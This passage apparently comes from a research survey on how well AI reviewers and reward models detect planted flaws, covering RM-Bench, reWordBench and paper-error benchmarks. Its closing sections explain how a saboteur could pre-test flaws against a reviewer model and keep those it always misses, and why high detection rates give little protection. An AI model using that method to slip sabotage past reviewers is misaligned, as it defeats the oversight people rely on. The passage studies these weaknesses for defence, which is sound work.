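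Other models praised a flaw because the design disclosed it. One noticed that image captions leaked some information the method shouldn't have, but preferred that design because it disclosed the leak, while the other design left the procedure unspecified. Highlighting the changed words would not have helped this model, because it had already noticed the difference and drew the wrong conclusion despite understanding part of the problem.

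The explanation condition in the previous section requires that the reviewer get an accurate explanation of the flaw, and none of these tests provides one. Yun and colleagues came closer by telling models that a medical abstract contained spin, but the spin still affected the models' ratings.

### Reward models and small errors

A reward model that can't distinguish a near miss from good work will train an agent to treat them as equally good. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests this with pairs of answers to the same question, where one is correct and the other has a small error, such as the wrong physics concept in an otherwise accurate explanation. A reward model judges a pair correctly if it scores the correct answer higher.

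Each answer in a pair is written in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. This gives nine comparisons per pair. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three of them, the styles match in three, and the flawed answer has the more elaborate style in the other three, which are the hard comparisons.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for a correct answer and 2 points for each step up in style. It then gives these results:

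| | Flawed answer: short | Flawed answer: long | Flawed answer: long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: short** | right | wrong | wrong |
| **Correct answer: long** | right | right | wrong |
| **Correct answer: long and formatted** | right | right | right |

This model detects the error in all three comparisons where the styles match, but it gets every hard comparison wrong because it adds more to the score for a step up in style than for being correct. A test with only the matched comparisons would give it 100% and miss this flaw. An agent trained on the model's scores would learn to format its answers before it learned to get them right.

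The researchers tested nearly 40 reward models, and even the best did little or no better than chance on the hard comparisons. In 2025, Skywork-Reward-V2's developers reported that their reward model averaged about 96% across all three kinds of comparison. Even if it got every other comparison right, an average that high requires about 88% accuracy on the hard ones. The newer model may still fail on errors subtler than those in the benchmark, or in styles the benchmark doesn't include.

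### Reward models and harmless rewording

The opposite error is to change the score when nothing important has changed. *reWordBench* (2025) tests for this by editing pairs from an existing benchmark, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. The edits preserve the meaning, or at least which answer is better. Some are paraphrases, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes others aimed at code, mathematics and safety questions. If a reward model scores the better answer higher before an edit but lower after it, the wording must have affected the scores.

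All the top reward models on the original benchmark were brittle under these small changes. The researchers reduced the problem by penalizing reward models during training for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores. Reward models trained this way were more consistent, and a language model trained with them gave better answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* tests a later training method on the same edits, so the 2025 results for standard reward models may not apply to current ones.

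A reward model could do well on one of these tests by making the other kind of error. If it gave every answer the same score, it would never react to a harmless rewording, but it also couldn't tell any correct answer from a flawed one. If it lowered the score for every departure from a reference answer, it would catch the extra zero in the dose program but would penalise the renamed variable as well. A useful reward model should meet both of these conditions, where y is the good program, z the one with the extra zero and y′ the renamed one:

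- R(y) − R(z) is large.
- |R(y) − R(y′)| is close to zero.

Penalising the reward model for scoring paraphrases differently helps with the second condition, but it could make the first harder to meet. A language model wrote some of the paraphrases, and the researchers acknowledge that these are not strictly guaranteed to keep the original meaning, although they looked reasonable in a small manual check. If a paraphrase of the trial sentence dropped "under 65", the penalty would train the reward model to ignore the omission it should detect. This is a realistic risk, because Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models often drop such limits when they summarise research.

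### Flaws chosen to get past the reviewer

In nearly all of these experiments, the person or model that planted the flaws did not optimise them to get past the reviewer. The researchers wanted realistic or varied errors, so the results show how often a reviewer catches a typical flaw from their collection, but a saboteur could pick the least typical one.

Some of the tests do select for difficulty. For *FLAWS*, Xi and colleagues had GPT 5 propose 9,154 errors. They discarded those that the model considered too easy or could locate itself, along with some that failed for technical reasons, which left 468. GPT 5 had missed all of these in the first search, but it later found 31% of a sample of them, with up to ten guesses per paper. A model that misses an error once may therefore find it on another try. A saboteur would get a flaw more likely to escape the reviewer by repeating the search and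 keeping only errors that the reviewer misses every time.

Testing sabotage ideas on a copy of a reviewer works better if the reviewer misses the same flaws every time. On SPOT, o3's misses were not very consistent, and its chance of finding a given error rose from 18% with one attempt to 38% with four. But when Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on the same papers, the extra runs found no additional errors. If GPT-5.5 consistently misses 29% of the flaws a saboteur thinks of, the saboteur needs to test only three or four on average to find one it misses. If a pool of reviewers consistently misses 7%, the average is about 14. Even a 93% detection rate therefore gives little protection against a saboteur who can test ideas on the same reviewers in advance, assuming those ideas are about as hard to detect as Litvak's errors.

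The test closest to real sabotage is ASMR-Bench (2026), a set of deliberately altered research code. The best reviewer's first suggested fix was correct 42% of the time.
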